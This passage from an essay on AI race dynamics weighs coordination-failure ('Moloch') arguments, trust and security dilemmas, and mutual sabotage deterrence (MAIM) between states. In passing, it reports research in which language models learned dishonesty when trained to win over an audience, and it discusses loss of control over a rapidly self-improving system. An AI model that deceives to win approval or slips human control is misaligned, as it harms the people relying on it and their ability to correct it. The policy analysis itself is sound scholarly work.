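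Arbel and Tokson's own evidence supports this reply. They point out that the leading companies change places on the performance rankings every month, and that many users switch between models based on price and convenience. They take this as a sign that no company will win a lasting economic prize. But when customers can leave easily, every company has to keep competing for them, as Anthropic's slower growth after Astra's release suggests.

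It is unclear how strongly this pressure pushes companies towards danger. Customers also care about cost and reliability, so they don't always reward whoever is first with the most powerful system. A company can also survive a bad year. Aschenbrenner recalls that Google seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and was a serious competitor again a year and a half later. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google could draw on huge profits from other products while it caught up.

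Commercial pressure is a poor reason for the public to accept the risk of hasty AI development, though it may explain why companies hurry. Grace writes in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter to most people, even though it matters a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors. Governments also have long experience regulating industries in which they compete. Arbel and Tokson note that every advanced economy regulates drugs, power plants and cars while competing to sell them. A safety test that all American AI companies had to pass would slow them all, so none would fall behind another. Some customers might switch to cheaper Chinese models, but that would be a much smaller loss than the one Vance and Aschenbrenner describe.

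## Should coordination failure be treated as a single enemy?

For Vance and Aschenbrenner, the enemy in the AI race is a rival state. People who fear the race itself more than losing it often say the enemy is coordination failure in general, and many call it Moloch. They take the name from *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Scott Alexander built the essay around part of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which blames the miseries of modern life on Moloch, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice.

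Alexander asks how a system that everybody hates can last. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. If citizens expect each other to enforce the rules, they all obey, although nobody benefits and no dictator is forcing them.

Alexander doesn't believe the demon exists. No one wants the shocks, and he personifies the system that produces them because thinking of it as an agent "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

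### Fourteen traps

The essay gives fourteen further examples. One is a prisoner's dilemma among 1,000 fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700. But if one farm then disconnects its filter, it saves $300 and loses only $1 from its own waste, so it earns $999 while the others drop to $699.

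In another example, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their time making art. Their numbers grow until food is scarce. Some rats give up art to search for food, and more of their young survive, so eventually no rat makes art. This can happen without any rat deciding that art is worthless. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops, cancer and governments that cut taxes to attract companies.

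In the last four examples, competition is weaker, and the result is lasting waste. Scientists keep using statistical methods they know are poor, because better ones would give them fewer striking results. Only 9% of Americans approved of Congress when Alexander wrote, but 62% of those who could name their representative approved of that person, so members had little reason to change.

Alexander thinks one principle unites these cases. People competing for something get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value, which in an AI race could be careful testing. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is further ahead than before, and what they gave up is gone. Alexander expects the process to continue until people have nothing left to trade away.

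Alexander gives four reasons why this hasn't happened yet. Resources are unusually plentiful now. Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable, since starving workers get little done. People sometimes coordinate. And companies and politicians often win by giving people what they want. An Ethiopian coffee grower, for example, must sell coffee that Americans like and offer jobs that Ethiopians will accept. But if a new pesticide raises the harvest and makes customers ill without their knowing why, competition will favour the growers who use it. Alexander fears that technology will weaken all four protections. A grower with coffee-picking robots no longer needs to attract workers.

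The prediction that competition will consume everything else people value holds only if competition is so intense that any sacrifice could decide who survives. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply, objects that real markets are seldom that competitive. Companies also differ from rats because the people running them can foresee danger and act, whereas evolution could not prepare for an approaching meteorite. AI is closer to Nintil's picture than to the rats' island, since a few rich companies do most of the leading work and their managers discuss the danger in public.

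### The gardener

"The opposite of a trap is a garden," Alexander writes, meaning a place where a single gardener decides what grows. The gardener is usually a government, which can fine fish farms that have no filter. Alexander also lists smaller institutions that have rules and ways to enforce them, such as guilds, friendships and groups of students who shun cheats. But the people who run institutions also compete for votes, jobs and status. Alexander suggests that a monarch might escape this competition because he has already won it, though everyone would then depend on the wishes of one person, who might be another Stalin. Several readers replied that no monarch has won for good, because he always needs generals and officials who could replace him.

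Even a perfectly run country would have competitors outside its borders, so Alexander concludes that the only lasting remedy is a gardener for the whole universe, and he hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values. It would have to improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up, because he expects competition between several superintelligences to be disastrous.

This remedy makes it harder to argue for slowing down an AI race. If the first superintelligence will rule permanently, every developer that trusts its own values has a strong reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner argues for a decisive American lead in much the same way. The remedy also works only if the superintelligence shares human values, and haste makes that less likely.

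### A god of missing technology

Richard Ngo sets out his objection in *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue between two friends, Carl and Allen. Carl blames most human suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, whom he uses as a symbol for missing technology. Because of Mot, he says, patients die of diseases that nobody can cure yet, children grow up poor, and people have no space elevators. Allen wants all these things too, but finds it odd to blame their absence on one god. He says that nothing is holding technology back, because lacking it is the normal state and escaping that state takes hard work. Where something does stand in the way, such as bad regulation, he thinks Carl should name that instead.

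Carl agrees with all of this and asks why it doesn't apply equally to Moloch. People start out without coordination, just as they start out without steam engines.

Allen says some coordination failures are different because they are blatant, in that everyone can see the better outcome. Carl replies that the wheel is about as simple as a machine can be, yet people carried loads for thousands of years before inventing it. Allen then argues that coordination is easier to fix because people could simply agree to act together. Carl calls this "a particularly seductive appeal to magic". In the last few centuries people have produced one new technology after another, while trust and competent government have been very hard to improve and easy to lose.

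Carl thinks Moloch seems more convincing than Mot because Alexander treats coordination as a single scale, from chaos to one person in charge of everything. On that scale, the only way to coordinate more is to centralise power. This criticism fits Alexander's final remedy better than his essay as a whole, which also credits friendships and guilds and openly worries about tyranny.

Carl thinks people build coordination piece by piece, and he compares the work to science, engineering and security. Like science, it needs ideas that seem strange until they work. Free speech was one, and so was the limited liability company, which he considers as important for prosperity as the steam engine. Like engineers, people who want to coordinate must get practical details right, including whom to consult, how to balance interests and how to fix the agreement when it goes wrong. They also need security,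 because others may hijack whatever they build. Fascists and communists both came to power by praising the benefits of acting together.

Carl would keep Moloch, the personification of coordination failure, as a rallying cry, but he wants to remove it as a "causal node in our ontologies", meaning something we cite to explain why the world is the way it is. He grants that blaming a god is better than blaming a few selfish people, but treating coordination failure as an enemy still encourages us to look for a single solution.

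### One name, several cures

Alexander's examples support Ngo's complaint about single cures, because they need different ones.

| Example | What keeps it going | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shocks | Everyone expects the others to punish disobedience | Enough people learning that the others would stop too |
| Fish farms | Disconnecting a filter pays, whatever the others do | A contract or fine that makes disconnecting costly |
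| Rats | Families that hold back leave fewer descendants | A limit on every family |
| Government subsidies to companies | Politicians want donations and the companies want the money | Campaigns that don't depend on those donors |

The shocks are a stag hunt, so information can end them. Nintil imagines a citizen who admits at a family dinner that the system is absurd. The relatives don't kill each other, and now each knows that the others agree. They tell trusted friends, and the rule gradually collapses, though this might take a long time in a country full of informers. Sharing information wouldn't help the fish farmers, who already know that they all hate the pollution.

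The farmers need a contract, and working out its details is the kind of work Ngo has in mind. If the contract takes effect only when all 1,000 owners sign, an owner who refuses gets nothing instead of $700. Each owner then has a reason to sign, but any one of them can block the deal or demand a bribe. If 900 signatures are enough, the deal is harder to block. But if exactly 900 owners sign, each signatory earns $600 and each of the 100 outsiders earns $900, so everyone would rather be an outsider. Under either version, a signatory gains $299 a month by secretly disconnecting its filter, so somebody has to inspect the filters.

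The subsidies aren't a coordination failure by the definition used here, because the companies that receive them would lose from the change. Reformers would have to defeat those companies politically, and better communication among the parties wouldn't help.

### What the replies change

Readers of Ngo's dialogue made several good objections. One reader notes that Carl uses "technology" in two senses. He means machines and medicines when he says that technology has advanced faster than coordination, but he includes social inventions when he praises the limited liability company. The same reader suspects that coordination has lagged partly because it receives so little funding, and would find Carl's argument more convincing if voting reform had received as much money as nuclear fusion.

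This reader also argues that coordination comes first, because the way people coordinate determines which technologies they build. Ngo's example of the wheel fits this well. Wheels are of little use without roads, and nobody builds roads before there are wheels, so people who can plan both together may get both sooner. In AI, the way companies and governments divide money between capability and safety research affects which safety techniques exist later. But technology also affects coordination. Spy satellites made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to sign arms treaties, because each could count the other's missile launchers. If coordination and technology influence each other, neither is the ultimate source of the world's problems.

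Some readers defend Moloch by narrowing its meaning to a competition in which people give up something they value for an advantage that disappears once everyone has done the same. The economist Robert H. Frank calls this a positional arms race. El and Zou borrowed Alexander's name for something close to it, the dishonesty that language models learned when training rewarded them for winning over an audience. On this reading the comparison with Mot fails, because a competition that rewards false claims encourages them, while a missing technology needs nothing to keep it missing. A researcher can also test how strongly the competition encourages false claims by changing the reward. However, the narrow meaning leaves out much of Alexander's essay, including the country of electric shocks, where nobody gets ahead by obeying.

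Ngo also dislikes the term "coordination failure" because it suggests a threshold between enough coordination and too little. He compares it to calling any car that can't exceed 80 miles per hour a technology failure, though even a slow car takes a great deal of technology to build. One of his readers gives the best answer, which is that people use "coordination" either to describe how actions fit together or to praise the result. The market coordinates the fish farms in the first sense, but all the owners would still like to change the outcome. Calling that outcome a coordination failure means that all the parties would prefer a different one, which is either true or false however much coordination exists.

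This answer addresses only part of Ngo's objection. The definition used here requires an alternative that the parties "could have reached together", but whether they could have reached it depends on the means they had. A thousand owners could sign a contract if they had courts, inspectors and a way to handle the last stubborn owner. Without those, calling the polluted lake a coordination failure is like calling smallpox deaths in 1700, before the vaccine existed, a vaccination failure. The label correctly identifies what would have helped, but it implies that people had it and neglected to use it.

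### From Moloch to a particular race

A lack of coordination could still be a cause even though, as Ngo points out, absence is the default, just as a lack of water can kill a plant. But watering a plant is a definite act with a known effect, while "more coordination" could mean a merger, a treaty, a shared test or a world government. Nobody can work out what would have happened with more coordination until someone specifies which kind.

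In the 2013 race model, the same disaster can correctly be blamed on either the lack of an agreement or the lack of better safety techniques. In the example with five very hostile developers who know nothing about anyone's capability, the risk of disaster is 60%. A binding agreement on full safety would reduce it to zero. Without an agreement, better safety techniques would do the same if they cut the speed lost to safety by 60%. In reality, neither would remove the risk so completely, since some developers might break the agreement or use the techniques to take new risks.

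Andrew Critch faced a similar challenge over his stories of automated companies, which describe a structural cause. A reader took him to imply that cooperation itself is the problem, and argued that every such story involves some other problem that people would like to cooperate to solve. Critch denied holding that view and replied that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it requires "being both good at cooperation and good at alignment".

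Something that is always present can't explain why events differ. OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety testing to days by April 2025, and it paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. No agreement bound it either time, so missing coordination can't account for the change. Neither can "race dynamics", if the phrase means only that OpenAI had rivals, because it had them both times.

Ngo's objection therefore applies to only some uses of "race dynamics". Allen would have accepted Mot as a name for overregulation, which is a specific obstacle that people can find and remove. A claim about a named contest can be just as specific, such as Gan's estimate of how much safer three developers would be if a head start counted for half as much. That estimate may be wrong, but Ngo's argument gives no reason to reject it. Rivalry of this kind is also more than the lack of an agreement, because it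 depends on investors, customers and a prize, and can strengthen or weaken while there is still no agreement.

Whether coordination helps also depends on who is coordinating and for what purpose. A commenter on *Don't Sleep on Coordination Takeoffs* calls it "just a tool, not a goal", welcoming neighbours who build a playground together but noting that people also coordinate to spread their religion by violence. Two developers who both prefer racing, as in the low-danger range of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, could coordinate perfectly without changing the outcome for the public.

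### What the name is good for

Brown (2024), in *Who is Moloch?*, defends the personification as a mental shorthand. Brown describes an airport where a few passengers crowd round the baggage belt. The others can't see, so they push forward too, and everyone waits longer. Brown argues that giving the problem a name and a face helps people recognise it and look for a way out.

Brown also notes that passengers often wait behind the yellow line, which gives everyone a good view and room to step in. They cooperate without a central authority imposing it, which Brown credits to their experience of both outcomes. The painted line must also help, since it shows everyone where to stand.

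A shorthand such as "Moloch" does no harm as long as the full explanation is available. Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who has done much to popularise the idea, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that countries can't agree to stop an arms race "because of Moloch, because of this trap of misaligned game theoretic incentives". The phrase about incentives is an explanation, and would be just as good without the name. If someone gives only the name, a listener can't tell whether the countries need reassurance, inspections or a change in what they gain by arming.

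The name may also motivate people. In Ngo's dialogue, Allen says that an enemy rouses tribal instincts which can serve a good cause, and Carl doesn't dispute it. But people who rally against a single enemy will expect a single victory, so it is hard to keep the name as a rallying cry without the theory behind it. One reader suggests dividing Mot into smaller gods, including one for smallpox who is already dead. The campaign against smallpox could treat it as a single enemy because it was one disease with an effective vaccine. AI developers who distrust each other, want the same customers and underestimate the same dangers have several problems, and solving one may leave the others untouched.

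Treating coordination failure as a single enemy can also distract people from cooperation that already works. Alexander saw Moloch in Las Vegas, where builders put enormous effort into attracting gamblers. Ngo points out that thousands of people there do their jobs better than they need to, and that the law keeps casinos out of most other American cities. Nintil's example from a technology race is PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, which competed so fiercely in late 1999 that many PayPal employees worked 100 hours a week. By February 2000 both companies' leaders feared a financial crash more than they feared each other, and in March they agreed to merge as equals. Nintil admits that this account, which comes from one of the people involved, may be tidied up. The two companies also faced a danger that neither could cause, and rivals can agree about that kind of danger more easily than about the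 danger of their own products.

The strongest argument for personifying coordination failure is that it discourages people from looking for someone to blame. One of Alexander's readers on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the essay had changed their view of the world, because so much of what is wrong is "the fault of no one". Two companies will find it harder to agree on anything if each thinks the other is wicked than if they think they share a problem.

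But sometimes people are at fault. Alexander writes that Moloch sets harsh business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter". Nintil doubts this even of sweatshops. An owner who conceals that a building is unsafe may not care much about the workers, and an agreement among owners wouldn't change that. Alexander's claim is plainly too strong for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 without an agreement. When an executive says that competition left no choice, the claim is about one company at one time, and others can check it against the company's cash, its lead and what its investors would have accepted. Competition may well explain why Anthropic won't wait 60 days after training a model while its rivals wait none, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic settled on 14 days when it might have tried 20 or 30.

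## Is the AI race a problem of trust, fear or deterrence?

If coordination failure isn't a single problem, anyone who wants to stop an AI race has to say which problem they mean. An executive who claims that competition left no choice is describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Developers might instead be willing to hold back but not trust each other to do the same. They might be frightening each other with steps meant only for protection. Or a dash for superintelligence may not yet be risky enough to deter a state that wants to try. These last three problems, of trust, fear and deterrence, have conflicting remedies.

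### Five conditions for trust

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, identified five conditions that would make AI companies more willing to spend on safety in the expectation that their rivals will too.

| Condition | Meaning | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful | Openness about plans and conduct |
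| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all are careful | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | A company loses little by being careful alone | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by racing past careful rivals | Fines and lawsuits over unsafe products |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if all race | Fines and lawsuits over unsafe products |

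The conditions are not interchangeable. Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Call a developer's payoffs A if both are careful, B if it is careful alone, C if it races alone and D if both race. Being careful is then the better choice if

p(A − C) > (1 − p)(D − B)

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, A − C is −1 and D − B is 1, so no amount of trust makes care the better choice. If angry customers reduce the payoff for racing past a careful rival from 4 to 2.5, care becomes the better choice when p is above two thirds. If the payoff for being careful alone also rises from 1 to 1.5, the threshold drops to one half. Trust matters only once shared care has a higher payoff than taking advantage of a careful rival. This is why Askell and colleagues regard the stag hunt as easier to solve. Any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the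 other way round.

Trust can also reinforce itself. A company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and one that visibly loses trust gives the rival a reason to trust it less. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, which stops one misread action from starting a cycle of distrust. In the pacing model described earlier, by contrast, developers respond to any sign of cheating by racing forever.

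Drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI, but the comparison suggests that companies can be careful without being on friendly terms, and can still compete over everything else.

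The weakest part of this approach is its assumption that everyone can tell who is cooperating. Askell and colleagues admit that real companies invest in safety to varying degrees, may spend too little without realising it, and may disagree about whether one of them has kept an agreement. In 2018, for example, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI can decide for itself whether a rival fits that description, so rivals can't rely on the promise. Very fast progress would make the problem worse, because companies would have few chances to reward careful rivals or punish hasty ones before the outcome was settled.

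### When winning is dangerous too

Restraint would be easier if neither side wanted to win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for an American race to superintelligence should also fear winning it. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman work out what else would follow from these assumptions, without defending them.

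One consequence is a risk of war. To be decisive, the advantage would have to defeat a rival's ability to strike back with nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the racing state might avoid an attack:

- The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to hurry.
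- The racing state might hide its progress. But the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, all of which a rival can watch.
- The rival might hold off because it expects to win. But then the race must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

The racing state is no better off whether or not its rival can steal its research, because a rival that can steal it keeps pace and one that can't has more reason to attack.

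A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it had built. Only a very rapid jump in capability would give it a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or stop a slow improvement. A rapid jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. If the state did keep control, the few people in command of the system would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies. If the United States won a race it had entered to defend democracy, this concentration of power might end democracy at home.

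If these dangers are large enough, states are in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the rule above, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so. Restraint would then be stable even if inspectors might miss some cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

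The 11% figure depends heavily on how bad it is to be left behind. If that were worth −100 instead of 0, and nothing else changed, a state would have to be 93% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A government that puts survival first might well judge being left behind to be that bad. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example, in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, even if China stays in control. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

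That example counts only the danger of losing control. If the risks of war and tyranny at home raised the total risk of going ahead above 20%, the United States should hold back even if it trusted China no more than before. The argument therefore works only if racing is about as dangerous to a state as losing, and if governments believe that it is. A government that is confident in its engineers and doubts that its rival would attack still has a reason to race. Leaders who expect to control the system themselves may not even count the concentration of power as a danger.

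Governments also face an obstacle to trust that the hunters in the stag hunt don't. Jervis points out that a state which is content today may not be later, because leaders change and can't bind their successors. A promise not to build superintelligence would have to hold under later leaders who hadn't made it.

### How protection frightens others

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so even states that want only to be left alone can end up arming against each other. Governments easily overlook this. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty, just as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was proof that the Soviet Union was planning aggression. American plans for AI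 can also make other states feel less safe. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, in a 2024 essay, urged democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He meant this to protect democracies, but it gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

The dilemma is more severe when a state would lose more if others took advantage of its restraint. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see whether trouble on the Continent became serious. Austria, with strong powers on every side, couldn't safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. A state with a wide margin of safety can choose after its rival has moved, which makes cooperation in a stag hunt much easier.

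It also matters whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. To judge which side has the advantage, Jervis asks how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and whether it does better to strike or to wait once both have armed. Some weapons are easier to classify than others. Missiles on submarines can retaliate against cities but are little use for finding and destroying the other side's submarines, so each side can build them without threatening the other's ability to strike back. Tanks and warships are much harder to classify. Jervis combines the two factors to describe four possible worlds.

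| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defensive forces look alike | Most dangerous. Peaceful states have to act like aggressors. | States can be fairly safe, but may misread each other. |
| They look different | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggression may succeed. | Safest. Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

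Governments' beliefs about these facts can matter more than the facts themselves. In 1914, European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so each had a reason to start a war once one seemed likely. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

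AI is hard to place in this table because experts disagree about how quickly rivals would catch up and whether nuclear forces would survive. If a short lead could disarm a nuclear power, attack has the advantage, but it probably doesn't if rivals catch up within months and nuclear forces survive. A government that fears the worst may act as European governments did in 1914.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about telling civilian and military AI apart. They concede that this is nearly impossible for AI in general, because the same systems have both civilian and military uses. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and that inspecting it would reveal few other secrets because nobody would yet depend on it. They add that such a project could become harder to spot if developers learned to spread training over many sites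 or to do it with far fewer chips.

Even without those changes, an inspector would find it harder to determine what a developer hopes to get from its computing than to measure how much it uses. The largest data centres also train the models that companies sell, and next year's programming assistant may be a step towards superintelligence. For now, AI belongs in the top row of the table.

The security dilemma also fits governments better than companies, because a company that falls behind may lose its customers but won't be conquered. For states, the fear can spread well beyond AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

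### Reassurance or firmness?

The remedy for a security dilemma is to seek safety in ways that don't threaten others. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii. Japan could then defend its home waters but not attack far beyond them, and the American fleet would have had trouble attacking Japan. Around 1960 some American analysts thought it would be good for both sides if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a state whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire them in a panic.

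Equivalent steps for AI would include repairing weaknesses in the software that runs power grids and making nuclear command systems harder to disrupt. Jervis also recommends breaking a large agreement into small ones, so each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. Two governments might start by warning each other of dangerous accidents and later agree to limits on training.

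Reassurance works only if the rival is frightened, not ambitious. In the 1930s many British leaders believed that misplaced fear had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler's complaints as limited and partly reasonable. Jervis thinks this policy helped destroy Europe. Firmness would have been better against Hitler, but against a frightened state it confirms the fear and speeds up the arms race.

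The approach gives the right policy for each kind of rival but no sure way to tell which kind a state is facing, and this is its weakest point. Plainly defensive weapons would help a state tell, since a rival that buys only those can't be planning an attack, but AI offers little evidence of this sort. A Chinese government that wanted to dominate its neighbours and one that feared American domination might both build large data centres and keep quiet about them.

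### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman count the threat of attack among the dangers of a race, but others hope to use that threat to prevent one. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made this case with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into an advantage that nobody could overcome. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain by seeking such an advantage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument in reply to its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

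Deterrence of this kind doesn't require trust. It also doesn't require the two states to agree about how hard superintelligence is to control, because a rival's success threatens a state whether or not the rival keeps control. *Against racing to AGI* notes that mutual deterrence would also have the advantage of slowing both states, whereas each side in an ordinary race tries to slow the other while speeding itself up.

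*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threats that could escalate from cyberattacks and secret tampering with a model to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. Its three precedents are the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War.

These cases show that states are willing to sabotage dangerous projects, but not that the threat of sabotage deters anyone. All three targets had started their programmes anyway, and North Korea went on to build an arsenal. Neither Iran nor Nazi Germany could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could. The best-known Allied raid, on a Norwegian heavy-water plant, took place in February 1943, eight months after Hitler's government decided not to build a bomb.

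Invented numbers can illustrate how effective the threat of sabotage would have to be. Suppose a state values a successful bid for superintelligence at 100, the present balance at 20, and a bid that ends in sabotage at −50. If q is the probability that the rival stops the bid, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − q) − 50q, which is less than 20 only if q is above about 53%. To stop the bid, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to act, and succeed. If each of these is 80% likely, given the ones before, q is only 51%, and the state does slightly better by trying. Modest doubts about each step can therefore be enough together to make deterrence fail, and critics have raised doubts about all three.

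### Detection, red lines and escalation

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that an arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. If only one side can do this, only the other side is restrained. Construction is easy to see from space, but a better training method might exist only in a few researchers' heads and files. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making data centres more open to view. That would help with detection, but it would bring back some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

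Critics also doubt that anyone could tell when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack unmistakably crosses a line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise says that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a believable commitment to respond, and finds that the current proposal doesn't meet the conditions for stability. Because AI improves gradually, a state may attack an ordinary business if it acts too early, or wait too long if it holds out for certainty.

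The order of events makes deterrence harder under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) than in the nuclear case. A country whose missiles can survive an attack can wait until after the attack to respond, and Jervis thinks this is why such missiles calm a crisis. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival finishes developing its AI, because afterwards it may be unable to. Each side therefore has a reason to act early on incomplete information, which Jervis considers one of the most dangerous features a crisis can have.

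Escalation is the third worry. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security and surveillance may make secret sabotage impossible. States could then only threaten missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Katzke and Futerman think a state might still attack in the hope of keeping the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict. The players weren't risking their own cities, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do, but it suggests that people who are losing a race readily think of attacking.

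Under MAIM, security measures that look defensive can threaten a rival. Guards, better locks and isolated networks protect a model from theft, but they also protect it from sabotage, which removes the rival's means of restraint. Jervis describes the same reversal with nuclear weapons, where a system that protects cities from missiles counts as threatening because it would let its owner attack safely. The protection Anthropic is adding for its model weights might therefore reassure Americans and worry a foreign government.

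*Superintelligence Strategy* answers some of these worries by proposing that states explain their ladders of escalation in advance and build data centres far from cities. A mistaken cyberattack would be easier to forgive than a mistaken missile strike, and an attack on a remote building would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is sensible to stabilise it. This is a good answer to people who would prefer a world without such threats, but it is less persuasive against Wildeford and MIRI, who doubt that the threats would work. Two frightened states might well sabotage each other repeatedly without either being deterred.

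### A rival six months ahead

Suppose an intelligence agency tells its government that a rival state is six months ahead in building AI that can improve itself. If the government believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will speed up and, at best, look for an agreement it can enforce. It would choose differently under the other three diagnoses.

| Decision | If the problem is trust | If it is fear | If it is deterrence |
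|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up? | Only if the rival refuses to stop | Only if defences would fail | No, because it invites sabotage |
| Open data centres to the rival? | Yes, in return for the same | Yes, if it shows peaceful aims | Yes, and leave them open to sabotage |
| Sabotage the rival's project? | No, because it would wreck any deal | No, unless attack is the only defence | Threaten to, and be ready to do it |

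A government that sees the race as a problem of trust would propose that both sides stop. But stopping now would preserve the leader's advantage, and a government that distrusts its rival won't want to stay six months behind permanently. The leader could offer to wait until the other catches up, as leaders sometimes do in the pacing model, or to share what its systems produce. Whether the proposal is worth the risk depends on how bad it would be to stop alone. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, an 11% chance that the rival would keep its word is enough to justify it. If being left behind would be a catastrophe, the chance might have to be above 90%.

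A government that sees the race as a security dilemma would first ask what its rival could do with a six-month lead. The dispute over the hydrogen bomb was about the same question. If the government's submarines and warning systems would still work, it can spend its money on protecting them and avoid a crash programme, which the rival could easily mistake for preparation to attack. But if no defence would hold, the same theory predicts strong pressure to strike first.

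If the government aimed for deterrence, it would tell its rival which step it will not tolerate, such as handing AI research over to thousands of AI systems without human direction. It would also make sure it could disrupt the rival's project, and let the rival know this without revealing how. Six months leaves little time to do all this, and the rival may take the forbidden step before the two sides have agreed on what counts as taking it.

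The report of a six-month lead could also be wrong, like the reports of a missile gap in the late 1950s. That gap did not exist, but proposing a joint halt to missile building would still have done the United States little harm, and protecting its bombers would have cost only money. Sabotaging Soviet missile sites to close the gap might have started a war.

If the report is right and the rival wants to dominate, negotiations would give the rival more time, and a threat might be the only thing that stops it. A state can offer a halt and threaten sabotage if the rival refuses, but preparing the sabotage may convince the rival that the offer is a trick. Protecting the state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons doesn't have this drawback. It reduces what the state would lose by trusting its rival, gives the state more time to find out what the rival wants, and doesn't make either side's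 AI project harder to sabotage.

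## What changes with many developers, rules and inspection?

A state or company that offers to hold back needs to know whether its rivals are holding back too, and this gets harder as the number of rivals grows. Most of the models so far have two or three developers, each working out its best reply to the others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates 100 developers that race each other in pairs and copy whoever is doing well. Its method, evolutionary game theory, comes from biology, where it explains how behaviour spreads among animals that don't work out a best reply.

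### Copying whatever pays

A race in this model takes W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays c for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s is more than 1. In each round the two developers divide an income, b, from their current products in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they split if they tie.

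An unsafe developer earns nothing in any round in which customers find out that it is unsafe. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. "Risk" below means the probability of such a setback for a developer that is never safe.

Developers compare their average earnings per round. A developer that earns less than another will probably copy the other's policy, and a larger gap makes this more likely. Occasionally a developer tries a different policy at random.

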